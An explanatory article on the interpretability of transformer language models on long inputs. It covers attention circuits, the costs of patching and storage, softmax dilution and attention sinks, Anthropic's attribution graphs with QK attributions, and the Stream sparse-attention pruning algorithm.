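# Sparse attention and the interpretability of language models on long inputs

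## How attention works, and why long inputs make it hard to analyse

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's output by the internal steps that produced it. With a language model, researchers are usually trying to explain why it continued a given text with a particular word. They study a model's internals because testing from outside can show that a model has some ability but never that it lacks one, a limit that Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field.

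Most detailed results so far come from very short inputs. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García et al., 2025) notes that many recent studies leave anything longer than 100 tokens to future work. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes. Leading models accept a million tokens. One response is to analyse models through sparse attention, in which each token draws on only a few earlier tokens and the analyst can ignore the rest. An explanation built this way may not hold for the full input or the original model. That depends on what attention does and on which parts of the analysis become harder as inputs get longer.

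### A transformer on five words

Given the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model continues with "are" rather than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular, so information about "keys" must reach the end of the prompt. If each word is one token, the context length T is 5.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, typically a list of some thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer adds to each vector and never overwrites it:

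vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and every position in the text has its own. The model predicts the next word from the stream at the last position, here "cabinet". Since that final vector is a sum, an analyst can take it apart again and ask how far each contribution pushed the model towards "are". (A rescaling step called layer normalisation spoils the sum a little; Barez and colleagues treat it as roughly a constant factor for any given input.)

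An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. It processes each position separately, so it can detect that "keys" is plural, but only attention can move information like this from one position to another.

The unit of attention is the head, and a model has hundreds or thousands of them. At every position a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It scores each earlier position s against the current position t by taking the dot product of t's query with s's key and dividing by √d, where d is the length of those vectors. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

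weight(t, s) = exp(score(t, s)) / sum over all u ≤ t of exp(score(t, u))

Suppose that at "cabinet" one head produces the scores 0 for "The", 3 for "keys", 0 for "to", 0 for "the" and 1 for "cabinet" itself. The exponentials are 1, 20.1, 1, 1 and 2.7, and they sum to 25.8. So "keys" gets a weight of 0.78, "cabinet" gets 0.11, and the other three words get 0.04 each. The head adds up the five value vectors in these proportions, multiplies the total by an output matrix, and writes the result into the stream at "cabinet".

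Repeating this at all five positions gives a 5 by 5 table of weights called the attention pattern. Ten cells are zero because no position can draw on a later one. The other fifteen are attention edges, each linking a position to itself or to a later one. In ordinary, dense attention, all fifteen weights are nonzero because an exponential is never zero. Sparse attention uses a table of ones and zeros, called a mask, to set most of them to exactly zero.

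A head does two separable things: it determines which positions to attend to and what information to move from them. Let h(t) be the residual stream at position t, and let W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O be the head's query, key, value and output matrices. The attention score is h(t)ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K h(s) / √d. The query and key matrices appear only as the product W_Qᵀ W_K, called the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. An attention pattern displays only this part of the head's behaviour. When the head attends to position s, that position sends W_O W_V h(s), and the product W_O W_V is called the OV circuit. In the example, the QK circuit links "cabinet" to "keys", while the OV circuit determines whether "plural" or "small metal object" is sent.

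Real heads are messier than the one in the example. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that a single head often does several unrelated jobs, and that attention patterns alone are often misleading.

### Circuits, and how to test them

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that together produce some behaviour. In the example, the circuit might consist of an early MLP that writes "plural" into the stream at "keys", a middle-layer head that copies it to "cabinet", and a late MLP that turns it into a preference for "are". Some researchers look for circuits that account for a class of prompts, such as sentences in which a verb must agree with a distant noun, while others trace one prompt at a time.

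A circuit starts as a guess. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and checking the proposal. The last step relies on interventions.

Ablation, the bluntest method, deletes a head's output or replaces it with the head's average output over many texts. The analyst then checks whether the model's preference for "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" shrinks. Activation patching is more precise because it changes only what differs between two prompts, whereas deleting a head removes everything it carries. The second prompt might be "The key to the cabinet", which calls for "is". The analyst runs the model on the second prompt and saves its internal activity, then reruns the first prompt with one component's activity replaced by the saved version. If replacing one head's output at "cabinet" flips the prediction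 to "is", that head carries at least some of the information about whether the noun is singular or plural.

Patching requires a separate run of the model for every component tested. Gradients can estimate the same effects with two forward passes and one backward pass instead of thousands of runs. The backward pass gives the slope of the output with respect to every internal activation, and multiplying each slope by the difference in that activation between the two prompts estimates the effect of patching it. Rosser and colleagues name two versions of this method: attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, and AtP*, which fixes some of its failures. The failures occur because the method approximates a curved function with a straight line. For example, a head that puts 0.999 of its weight on one token is on a nearly flat stretch of the softmax, so the estimated effect of changing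 its query is close to zero even when actually swapping the query would shift its attention to other tokens.

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the computation the model performs, and researchers test it with interventions. For example, if the full model scores "are" 4 points above "is", and the lead is still 3.6 points after everything outside the proposed circuit is ablated, the circuit accounts for 90% of the effect. However, Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis may find one real pathway and miss others that do the same job, and that this is hard to detect. Ablating a head can also make it look unimportant because a later head may compensate for its loss.

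This is manageable for a five-word input. Longer inputs require more storage, more computation and more reading by the analyst, and these grow at different rates.

### Storage

An attention pattern for 100,000 tokens has 10 billion cells. In 16-bit numbers, at two bytes each, one head's pattern for one input takes 20 GB. Rosser and colleagues start from that figure and put the cost of keeping every pattern in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers of 8 heads, at 3.84 TB. Their own inputs multiply to more than that: 34 × 8 × 20 GB is 5.44 TB. (A model of 24 layers would give 3.84.)

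Both totals also assume that every head can attend to the whole input, but most heads in this model cannot. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes five "local" layers for each "global" one, and a local layer attends to only the most recent 1,024 tokens. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the global layers in the 4B version are numbers 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30, which leaves 29 local layers. At 100,000 tokens, the 40 global heads need 0.80 TB. The 232 local heads need only 0.05 TB in total, because their rows hold 1,024 entries instead of 100,000. The corrected total is about 0.85 TB, less than a quarter of the published figure.

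Gemma 3 is not unusual here. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a model in which 27 of 32 layers see only 128 tokens back, and *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) one with three 2,048-token layers for each global layer. The Llama 3.1 models have no such windows, and Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, list their head counts. The same arithmetic for all of them, at 100,000 tokens:

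| Model | Layers × heads | If every head saw everything | With the model's own windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 × 8 | 5.4 TB | 0.85 TB |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 52 × 32 | 33 TB | 8.8 TB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 × 32 | 20 TB | 20 TB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 × 128 | 323 TB | 323 TB |

At a million tokens the global part of each total grows a hundredfold.

Running the model does not require that much memory. In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) showed how to compute exact attention without ever writing the full table of scores to a chip's main memory. Their program loads a block of keys and values into the small, fast memory next to the processor and scores a block of queries against it. It then discards the scores, keeping only a running maximum, a running sum of exponentials and a partial output for each row, which it rescales whenever a new block changes the sum. The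 extra memory grows in proportion to T, while the arithmetic still grows with T². On GPT-2 medium at 1,024 tokens, traffic to main memory fell from 40.3 to 4.4 GB and the running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. The number of operations rose by about an eighth, because the program recomputes scores in the backward pass instead of storing them.

An analyst can do the same, computing any row of any pattern when needed from one stored query and the stored keys. At 100,000 tokens a row takes 200 kilobytes, and the last row of every head in Gemma 3 4B, which shows where the final position draws its information from, comes to 54 megabytes at most. The keys and values also take much less space than the full patterns. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, they add 4.7 GB to the 4B model at 32,768 tokens. Only someone who wants every row at once needs terabytes, so the storage figure is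 a weaker argument for sparse methods than it looks.

### Computation

Recomputing a row is cheap. Finding out whether anything in it matters is not.

On the five-word prompt, each of Gemma 3 4B's 272 heads has 15 edges, for a total of 4,080. Patching them one by one requires 4,080 short runs, which would take an afternoon at most. At 100,000 tokens, a single global head has 5 billion edges. The 40 global heads together have 200 billion, and the local heads have another 24 billion. At one run per second, testing each edge once would take about 7,000 years.

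Models also run more slowly on long inputs, and attention is much of the reason. *The Sparse Frontier* (2025) puts attention at 76% of the computation needed to process 64,000-token inputs in Qwen 14B, which has no short attention windows, and at 42% in Gemma 12B, which does. Gemma's share rises to 54% at 128,000 tokens.

There are ways to reduce the number of runs, but each has a drawback. Gradient approximations need only three runs, but they produce 224 billion estimates, each with its own error. Patching whole heads takes 272 runs regardless of input length, but it identifies only the head, not the text it drew on. Grouping tokens into blocks of 32 divides the number of edges by about a thousand, but it no longer distinguishes individual words. Any method that tests edges one at a time will also miss a fact that travels by two routes at once, because blocking just one route doesn't change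 the output.

### Reading

Even with unlimited computing time, a person would still have to interpret the edges that remain after pruning, and a prompt of a few dozen words can already take an analyst hours. At 10,000 tokens, one global head has 50 million edges, so an algorithm that removes 99% of them still leaves half a million.

The edges also change their meaning as the input grows, because of the softmax. Its weights sum to one, so every added token takes a share. If one key scores g above all the others, which tie, its weight among N tokens is

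eᵍ / (eᵍ + N − 1)

With g = 5, the favoured key gets an attention weight of 0.97 in a five-token prompt, 0.60 among 100 tokens, 0.015 among 10,000 and 0.0015 among 100,000. The key and query are the same in each case, and the favoured token still gets 148 times the weight of any other token, but in the longest prompt there are 99,999 other tokens. Discarding weights below 0.01 is sensible on a short prompt, but at 100,000 tokens it would remove the one edge that matters.

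To keep the same attention weight as the input grows, a token needs a score lead over the others that grows with the logarithm of the input's length, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains. To receive half the total weight, it needs a lead of about 4.6 among 100 tokens and 11.5 among 100,000. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that a transformer with a finite vocabulary cannot increase this lead indefinitely. The gap between its highest and lowest scores has a ceiling δ, so no token's weight among N tokens can exceed e^δ / N. They also trained a small network to find the largest of up to 16 items. It concentrated its attention on the correct item at those sizes, but its attention spread out as they kept doubling the number of items.

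The input length at which this becomes a problem depends on the spread, δ. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues found an average spread of 5.7 across the heads of Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B, close to the lead in the example above. But the largest spread in the 2B model was 14.8, and a head with a lead of that size would still give its highest-scoring token a weight of 0.96 among 100,000 tokens. The theorem describes what happens once inputs are long enough, and for some heads that length is far beyond any input in use.

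Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured the effect in a model of 0.6 billion parameters. They trained it to name the document that answers a query, with 256 documents in its input, and then tested it on up to 10,000 documents, about a million tokens. On one standard set of questions, its accuracy fell from 95.8% with 500 documents to 0.2% with 10,000. In layer 19, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the size of that output barely changed. Individual heads still ranked the right document first more often than the model named it, so the attention scores still contained part of the information, but the averaging obscured it.

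That is a model far outside its training range, and a common remedy is to multiply all scores by a constant times log N. A score lead of g then becomes a weight advantage of N raised to a power proportional to g, which keeps up with the growing number of competing tokens if the power is at least one. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026), this rescaling raised one model's success at finding a single hidden sentence in 64,000 tokens from 1% to 100%. On a harder task, following a chain of variable assignments, it raised success only from 0% to 21%. *Scale-invariant attention* (Anson, Wang and Aitchison, 2025) reports that under log N scaling, attention to the most recent hundred tokens still dwindles as the input grows. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) presents a theory in which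 the right strength of rescaling depends on how many competitors score close to the top. Gollapudi and colleagues combined rescaling with a form of sparse attention that admits only some documents to the middle layers, and accuracy at a million tokens recovered to 20.0%, level with a conventional search model built on the same base. Whether a particular head suffers from dilution therefore has to be measured in each model.

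Attention weights can also mislead because information rarely reaches its destination in one step. The information that "keys" is plural might move from "keys" to "to" in one layer and from "to" to "cabinet" in the next. With two layers, there are four routes from "keys" to "cabinet", the last position, including those where the information stays in place for a layer. With three layers, there are ten. Information that starts at "cabinet" has only one route, however many layers there are. In a 34-layer model with no short attention windows, there are about 10¹²⁸ routes from the first of 100,000 tokens to the last.

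Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* that an input token's influence on the final vector is at most a constant times a sum over all the token's routes to that vector, where each route contributes the product of the attention weights along it. Early tokens have more routes than late ones, and information from all of them has to fit into one final vector of fixed size, which causes the crowding called over-squashing. The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, which they are not, and gives only a maximum for the influence, not its actual size. Still, it is consistent with a strange result. When asked for the last digit of a long run of ones ending in a zero, Gemini 1.5, then a leading model, began to answer "one" at around 300 digits. It did much better when the zero came first. In Gemma 7B, the final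 vectors for two runs of ones, one of them a digit longer, became almost indistinguishable at the machine's numerical precision at around 50 digits. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors distinguishable.

Those models are old, and newer ones may not fail in the same way, but the route-counting holds for any transformer with global attention. A fact from early in a long document may therefore arrive along many faint paths, so that removing any single edge makes no visible difference. Depth adds to the problem because the residual stream tends to grow as layers add to it, making an early layer's output a smaller and smaller fraction of a late layer's input (*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, 2026).

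Conversely, a large attention weight can mean almost nothing. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token of the input, whatever that token is. It is often just a marker for the beginning of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In a 2025 paper, Barbero and colleagues counted the heads that gave the first token at least 0.8 of their attention on average over 170 prompts. These made up 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

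They explain sinks as a way for a head to do nothing. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing to contribute puts them on the first token, where they have little effect because that token's value vector is small. For example, one head in Gemma 7B attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. Idle heads also keep the vectors at different positions from blending into one another over many layers. When the researchers changed one word of a prompt in Gemma 7B, the effect spread much further through the model without the start marker than with it. Small models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many.

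When a head puts most of its attention on the sink, an analyst can probably skip that head for that position, which leaves less to read. But a mask that keeps each head's strongest edges will keep the sink edges first, and a ranking of tokens by the attention they receive will tend to put a marker with no content at the top.

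## Explaining attention on short prompts: Anthropic's attribution graphs

An attention pattern can show that a head at "cabinet" drew heavily on "keys", but not what about "keys" produced the high score or what later layers did with the information. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one of the most detailed methods for explaining both. It published a method for tracing the steps behind a single predicted word in March 2025 and extended the method to attention that July. Most of Anthropic's examples are prompts of one or two sentences.

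### Transcoders

The method starts with the MLPs. An MLP's neurons, the individual outputs of its nonlinear function, are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A likely reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept over many neurons.

A transcoder is a wider network that researchers train to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, with a penalty for having many units active at once. They call its units features. Only a tiny fraction are active on each token, and a person can often say what a feature responds to, such as the word "digital".

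Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If a(k) lists the feature activities at layer k, the reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = sum over k ≤ ℓ of W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k)

where each W_dec is a learned matrix. This shortens explanations. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version collapsed them into features at layer 1. The drawback is that if the original model really does build up "Copenhagen" step by step, the shorter explanation hides it.

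The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time, had 30 million features. On average 235 were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. The transcoder for an 18-layer research model did better, with 88 active features and an error of about 11.5%. But when the researchers ran that model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs, its top prediction matched the original's on only half of a test set with the easy cases removed.

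### Attribution graphs

A replacement model that matches the original model's output half the time can't explain a particular prediction, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add the difference between the real MLP output and its reconstruction as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and layer-normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The constants guarantee that the corrected model reproduces the original output exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

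An attribution graph is a diagram of this corrected version on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the candidate output words and the constants, which they call error nodes. An edge from feature j to feature i has the weight

edge(j → i) = a_j · w(j → i)

where a_j is the activity of feature j, and w adds up every route from j to i through the residual stream and the heads' OV circuits. The edges into a feature sum to its total input.

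A single number can describe each edge only because attention is frozen. With the attention weights fixed, doubling a feature at "keys" doubles its contribution at "cabinet". If the weights could change, doubling the feature would also change the attention score and, through the softmax, the share of attention every other word receives.

The attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To prune it, the researchers take the absolute values of the edge weights and rescale the weights into each node to sum to one, which gives a matrix A. The sum A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I, then measures each node's influence on every other node over paths of all lengths. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves one node in ten and about one edge in 500.

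The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the pruned graph for this prompt is easy to follow. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote the word's first letter in the right position, and these combine into "say DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly on the attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed.

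Sometimes that omission removes the whole explanation. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output. The edge is accurate, but it doesn't show why the model copied that word rather than another. The researchers concede that this makes the graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

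### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, supplied the missing half. They trained a sparse autoencoder at each layer, a relative of the transcoder that rewrites the residual stream itself as a sum of features:

h(t) = sum over i of a_i(t) v_i + b + e(t)

Here a_i(t) is the activity of feature i at position t, v_i is its direction in the stream, b is a constant bias and e(t) is whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. Substituting this sum for h(t) and h(s) in the formula for the attention score and multiplying out gives

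score(t, s) = sum over i, j of a_i(t) a_j(s) · v_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K v_j / √d + terms with b and e

Each term in the double sum is a QK attribution, the contribution of one query-side feature paired with one key-side feature. Suppose a head at the second "Aunt" gives "Sally" a score of 3.4. An analyst might find that 2.5 comes from pairs involving "name of an aunt or uncle", 1.2 from pairs involving names in general, and −0.3 from everything else. (Those numbers are invented, but real lists have the same form.)

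The formula leaves out the distance between tokens. Many models rotate their queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so a score also depends on this distance, which no feature represents.

### Head loadings and checkpoints

A list like this explains one head at one pair of positions. A 12-token prompt has 78 such pairs, so a model with 1,024 heads would produce about 80,000 lists. The analyst needs to know which heads carried the important edges.

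In the March graphs this is very hard to work out, because an edge may span many layers and pass through several heads. With eight heads per layer, information can get through each layer in nine ways, either through one of the heads or straight along the residual stream. Over ten layers that makes about 3.5 billion possible routes, not counting the different positions the information could visit in between.

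Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by placing features at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. They call this checkpointing. An edge can now pass through at most one head at a time, and its attention part splits into one term per head, the head loading:

loading = a_j(s) · a_i(t) · (u_iᵀ W_O W_V v_j) · weight(t, s)

The source feature j is at position s, and the target feature i is at position t in the next layer. The vector u_i is the target's direction. The bracket measures how well the head's OV circuit turns the source into the target, and the last factor is the attention weight. The analyst picks an important edge, finds the heads with the largest loadings, and reads their QK attributions at those two positions.

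With checkpointing, edges cross MLPs that transcoders have not made linear, so the researchers can only estimate the effects from gradients, and an edge may hold only for that exact prompt. They also tried replacing the attention layers with transcoder-like parts and putting autoencoders on the attention outputs. Both methods kept the MLP steps linear, but errors built up until error nodes dominated the graphs.

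### Aunt Sally

With these tools, the explanation of "Sally" has two stages.

At the first "Sally", a group of heads attends to the word before it, "Aunt". Query-side "first name" features match key-side features for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". The heads then write to the residual stream at "Sally" that the previous word was "Aunt", so that position now represents both the name and the fact that it belongs to an aunt.

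At the second "Aunt", other heads give "Sally" a high score because it is a name and because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. Their OV circuits carry "Sally" forward to the second "Aunt", where it becomes "say Sally".

To test the second stage, Kamath and colleagues selected the heads with high loadings between the two words, roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. They scaled down the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" only in those heads' QK circuits, without changing what the heads would copy. Haiku stopped producing "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. This is good evidence that the features direct attention, because the intervention directly changed only where the heads attend.

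The number of heads is less encouraging, since 3 to 10% of a model with 1,024 heads would be 31 to 102 heads for a task as simple as repeating a name. The researchers suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", later heads start doing so, the same compensation that can mislead ablation tests. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to get the same effect.

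A variant with "Aunt Mary Sue" showed two independent matches in the same attention scores. "Mary" on the query side paired with "token after Mary" on the key side, and aunt-name features paired with each other, but the two matches interacted little. The researchers left open what happens when a text mentions several aunts, which would be normal in a novel-length input. Presumably the model should favour the most recent aunt, which would require the positional information that their lists omit.

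### Choosing and checking answers

Haiku was asked when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A to C, and it answered "B". The March graph traced this answer to the letter B in the question but did not explain why the model chose that letter. QK attributions showed the heads that carry this letter match "correct answer" features on the key side, and do so more strongly when the text calls for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing those features on option B and injecting them on A or C changed the model's answer. However, error nodes obscured how the model had marked 1945 as correct.

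Asking Haiku whether a banana is yellow shows why it matters which attention head carries an edge. Replacing "yellow" with "red" changes the answer from "Yes" to "No", but in both cases the decisive features receive strong input from "banana", with no obvious difference except in which heads carry it. Pairing a "yellow" query with a "banana" key raises the attention score in one group of heads and lowers it in another, and a "red" query does the reverse. Steering the query from yellow towards red in these heads was enough to flip the answer. The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

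### Errors and hours

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried. Error nodes are one cause of failure. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, nearly every node at the scrambled words was an error node, and the tracing stopped there.

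Accuracy also falls with depth. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed a feature in both the 18-layer model and its corrected stand-in, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew in later layers, especially in the size of the effects. Attention was frozen in both models, so the test couldn't detect errors that arise when a disturbance moves attention elsewhere. A separate test on 20 prompts gave a more favourable result. The influence of one feature on another, as calculated from a graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature.

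Understanding a circuit also takes a few hours of human effort, even on prompts of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimate that getting the overall picture takes one to two hours, plus time for validation. Each graph also explains just one output word. For a chat of about 50 words on law schools, they traced only the word at which the model abruptly changed the subject.

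Language models have since taken over part of this work. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini label features and sort them into groups, for about $0.05 on a graph of 40 to 80 features and $0.60 on one of about 585. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, its groups scored at least as well as the human groups on automated tests of interpretability. On 100 questions like "the capital of the state containing Dallas", it found the intermediate step in 97. But its labels were too coarse to show the known structure of arithmetic, and the method ignores where in the prompt a feature is active. That matters little in one sentence, but in a long document the same feature may have quite different roles in places a thousand pages apart.

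*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons by the input tokens that drive them and the outputs they affect. The preceding eight tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The texts were at most 128 tokens long, so short snippets may be a poor basis for labels even for short inputs.

### What grows with the input

Only some of these difficulties come from length. The figures in the table are based on Haiku's 235 active features per token and, for the QK attributions, an assumed 100 active features at each position in a single layer.

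| Quantity | 12 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Active features | 2,820 | 23.5 million |
| Pairs of active features | 4 million | 280 trillion |
| Pairs of positions, per head | 78 | 5 billion |
| Rivals to one key, at the last position | 11 | 99,999 |
| Feature pairs in one attention score | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Layers over which errors build up | 18 | 18 |

The error that accumulates through the layers depends on the model's depth, so a longer prompt doesn't by itself increase it. A longer prompt does add error nodes, but their share of the influence need not rise. That share might still rise if the transcoders are less accurate on long texts, which the published scores don't test because they come from short sequences.

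Computation is a bigger problem. Building a full graph takes one backward pass per active feature. Longer inputs need proportionally more passes, and each pass covers more text, so total computation grows at least with the square of the input length. Labelling is cheaper, but annotating the graph for one output word after 100,000 tokens would still cost about $2,400, at Patel and colleagues' rate of roughly a tenth of a cent per feature and with nine nodes in ten pruned away.

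The softmax causes a subtler difficulty. Taking the logarithm of an attention weight gives

log weight(t, s) = score(t, s) − log(sum over u of exp(score(t, u)))

QK attributions explain only the first term, while the second depends on every position in the input. In the earlier example of a key with a score lead of 5, the QK attributions would be the same whether the input had five tokens or 100,000. The head loading would be about 650 times smaller with 100,000 tokens, because the attention weight is one of its factors, and the QK attributions would not explain that difference.

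Comparing two positions cancels the second term, so an analyst can identify exactly which features gave "Sally" a higher score than "visiting". Kamath and colleagues have the scores for every position, including negative contributions, but no automatic way to pick out the ones that kept a head from attending elsewhere. An analyst can check 11 competing positions by hand, but not 99,999.

### Attempts at longer prompts

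Public tools could at first handle only short prompts. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, August 2025) announced graphs for the model Qwen3-4B on the website Neuronpedia, with prompts limited to 64 tokens until memory use improved. The display used a scrolling mode for prompts longer than 16 tokens.

Work in 2026 has mostly dealt with this by capping the size of the graph. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) keeps the 7,500 most influential features, which cuts the time per graph to between a few seconds and a minute or two. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses graphs to predict whether generated code is correct, keeps at most 8,192 and skips any prompt longer than 550 characters, perhaps 150 tokens. The number of prompts is also limited. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), with a budget of 360 features per token, describes 100 prompts as a substantial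 evaluation.

Capping the number of nodes limits computation, but the graph then includes a smaller share of the active features as the input grows. At 235 features per token, 7,500 nodes can hold everything active in a 32-token prompt. For 100,000 tokens, the same cap allows one feature for every 13 tokens. That may be enough if the output depends mainly on a few passages. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues describe a procedure that starts at the output, repeatedly expands the most influential nodes found so far, and stops at a set number. It counts only the influence a feature has through nodes already expanded, so it could miss a fact that affects the output through many weak paths.

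Another option is to use coarser units. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studies prompts that include retrieved documents and adds up the attributions at each token, so the nodes are tokens instead of features. The graph still shows which passages influenced which, but no longer shows what information passed between them. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces only selected tokens of a model's written reasoning and assembles them into sentence-level graphs, which requires choosing the important tokens in advance.

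The July 2025 extension has spread slowly. In August 2025, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues noted in *The Circuits Research Landscape* that nobody had yet reproduced it on open models. *ADAG* and the work on retrieved documents still hold attention fixed, and in September 2026 *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* still listed attention routing as something the standard graphs don't explain. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) takes a different approach, splitting the model's weights into components and each attention score into a sum over pairs of them. It computes a separate sum for each distance between query and key, which includes the positional effect that QK attributions omit.

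Anthropic has since built *HeadVis* (2026), an interactive tool for studying what attention heads do, but better displays don't reduce the number of tokens competing in the softmax. Changing the model might reduce that number. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrains models to use sparse attention, which leaves fewer connections per token to explain.

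## Stream: an algorithm that prunes attention to its strongest blocks

An analyst can also make attention sparse without retraining, by discarding most of the edges while the original model runs. Rosser and colleagues, at Oxford and Spotify, released an algorithm for this called Stream in October 2025 and revised their paper in February 2026. They call the general approach Sparse Tracing. For every head, Stream searches for the stretches of earlier text with the highest attention scores and masks the rest. If the model still produces the same next words, the analyst can use the remaining edges to trace where the information may have come from.

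Stream is a light adaptation of hierarchically pruned attention (HiP), which Lee, Park and colleagues introduced in *HiP Attention* (2024) to make models run faster. HiP needs no training and doesn't change the model's weights. Mistakes in choosing edges matter more for explaining a model than for serving it to customers, where a few are acceptable if the answers stay good, because any edge the search overlooks is missing from the explanation.

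### Masking the softmax

Let M be the sparse mask, with M(t, s) = 1 where position t may draw on position s and 0 elsewhere. HiP and Stream replace every masked score with minus infinity before applying the softmax:

masked score(t, s) = score(t, s) if M(t, s) = 1, and −∞ if M(t, s) = 0

The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the new weights are

weight_M(t, s) = M(t, s) exp(score(t, s)) / sum over u ≤ t of M(t, u) exp(score(t, u))

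The best mask of a given size would keep the highest scores in each row. But finding them exactly requires computing every score, the quadratic computation that the method is supposed to avoid. HiP therefore computes a small sample of the scores and estimates where the high ones are.

### The search

Stream groups queries into blocks of b_q consecutive tokens and keys into blocks of b_k. A third setting, k, sets how many key blocks each query block may keep. Rosser and colleagues suggest blocks of 32 tokens for roughly sentence-level analysis and 128 for paragraphs. These blocks are much larger than those in the original HiP, where Lee and colleagues used key blocks of two tokens by default and tried none larger than eight.

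For each query block in each head, the search runs as follows:

1. Divide the key blocks into k equal branches.
2. Split every branch in half, which gives 2k smaller branches.
3. Score each of these by its first block only. The score is the largest dot product between any query in the query block and any key in that first block.
4. Keep the k branches with the highest scores and discard the others.
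5. Repeat from step 2 until every branch is a single block.

Stream also gives a score of minus infinity to any branch that lies entirely after the query block, since no position can attend to later text.

All 32 tokens in a query block share one row of the mask. Because step 3 takes a maximum, a strong match for one token can determine which blocks the other 31 keep. Raw scores from different queries also aren't really comparable, since the softmax only compares scores within one row. This matters most at the end of the input, where the position that produces the answer shares its k blocks with the 31 tokens before it.

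### Time and memory

There are T/b_q query blocks. Each needs at most log₂(T/b_k) rounds of splitting, each round scores 2k branches, and each score takes b_q × b_k dot products. Multiplying these together, b_q cancels and the total is

2 · k · b_k · T · log₂(T/b_k)

If k and b_k stay fixed as the input grows, this is O(T log T). The sparse attention itself adds only k · b_k · T dot products.

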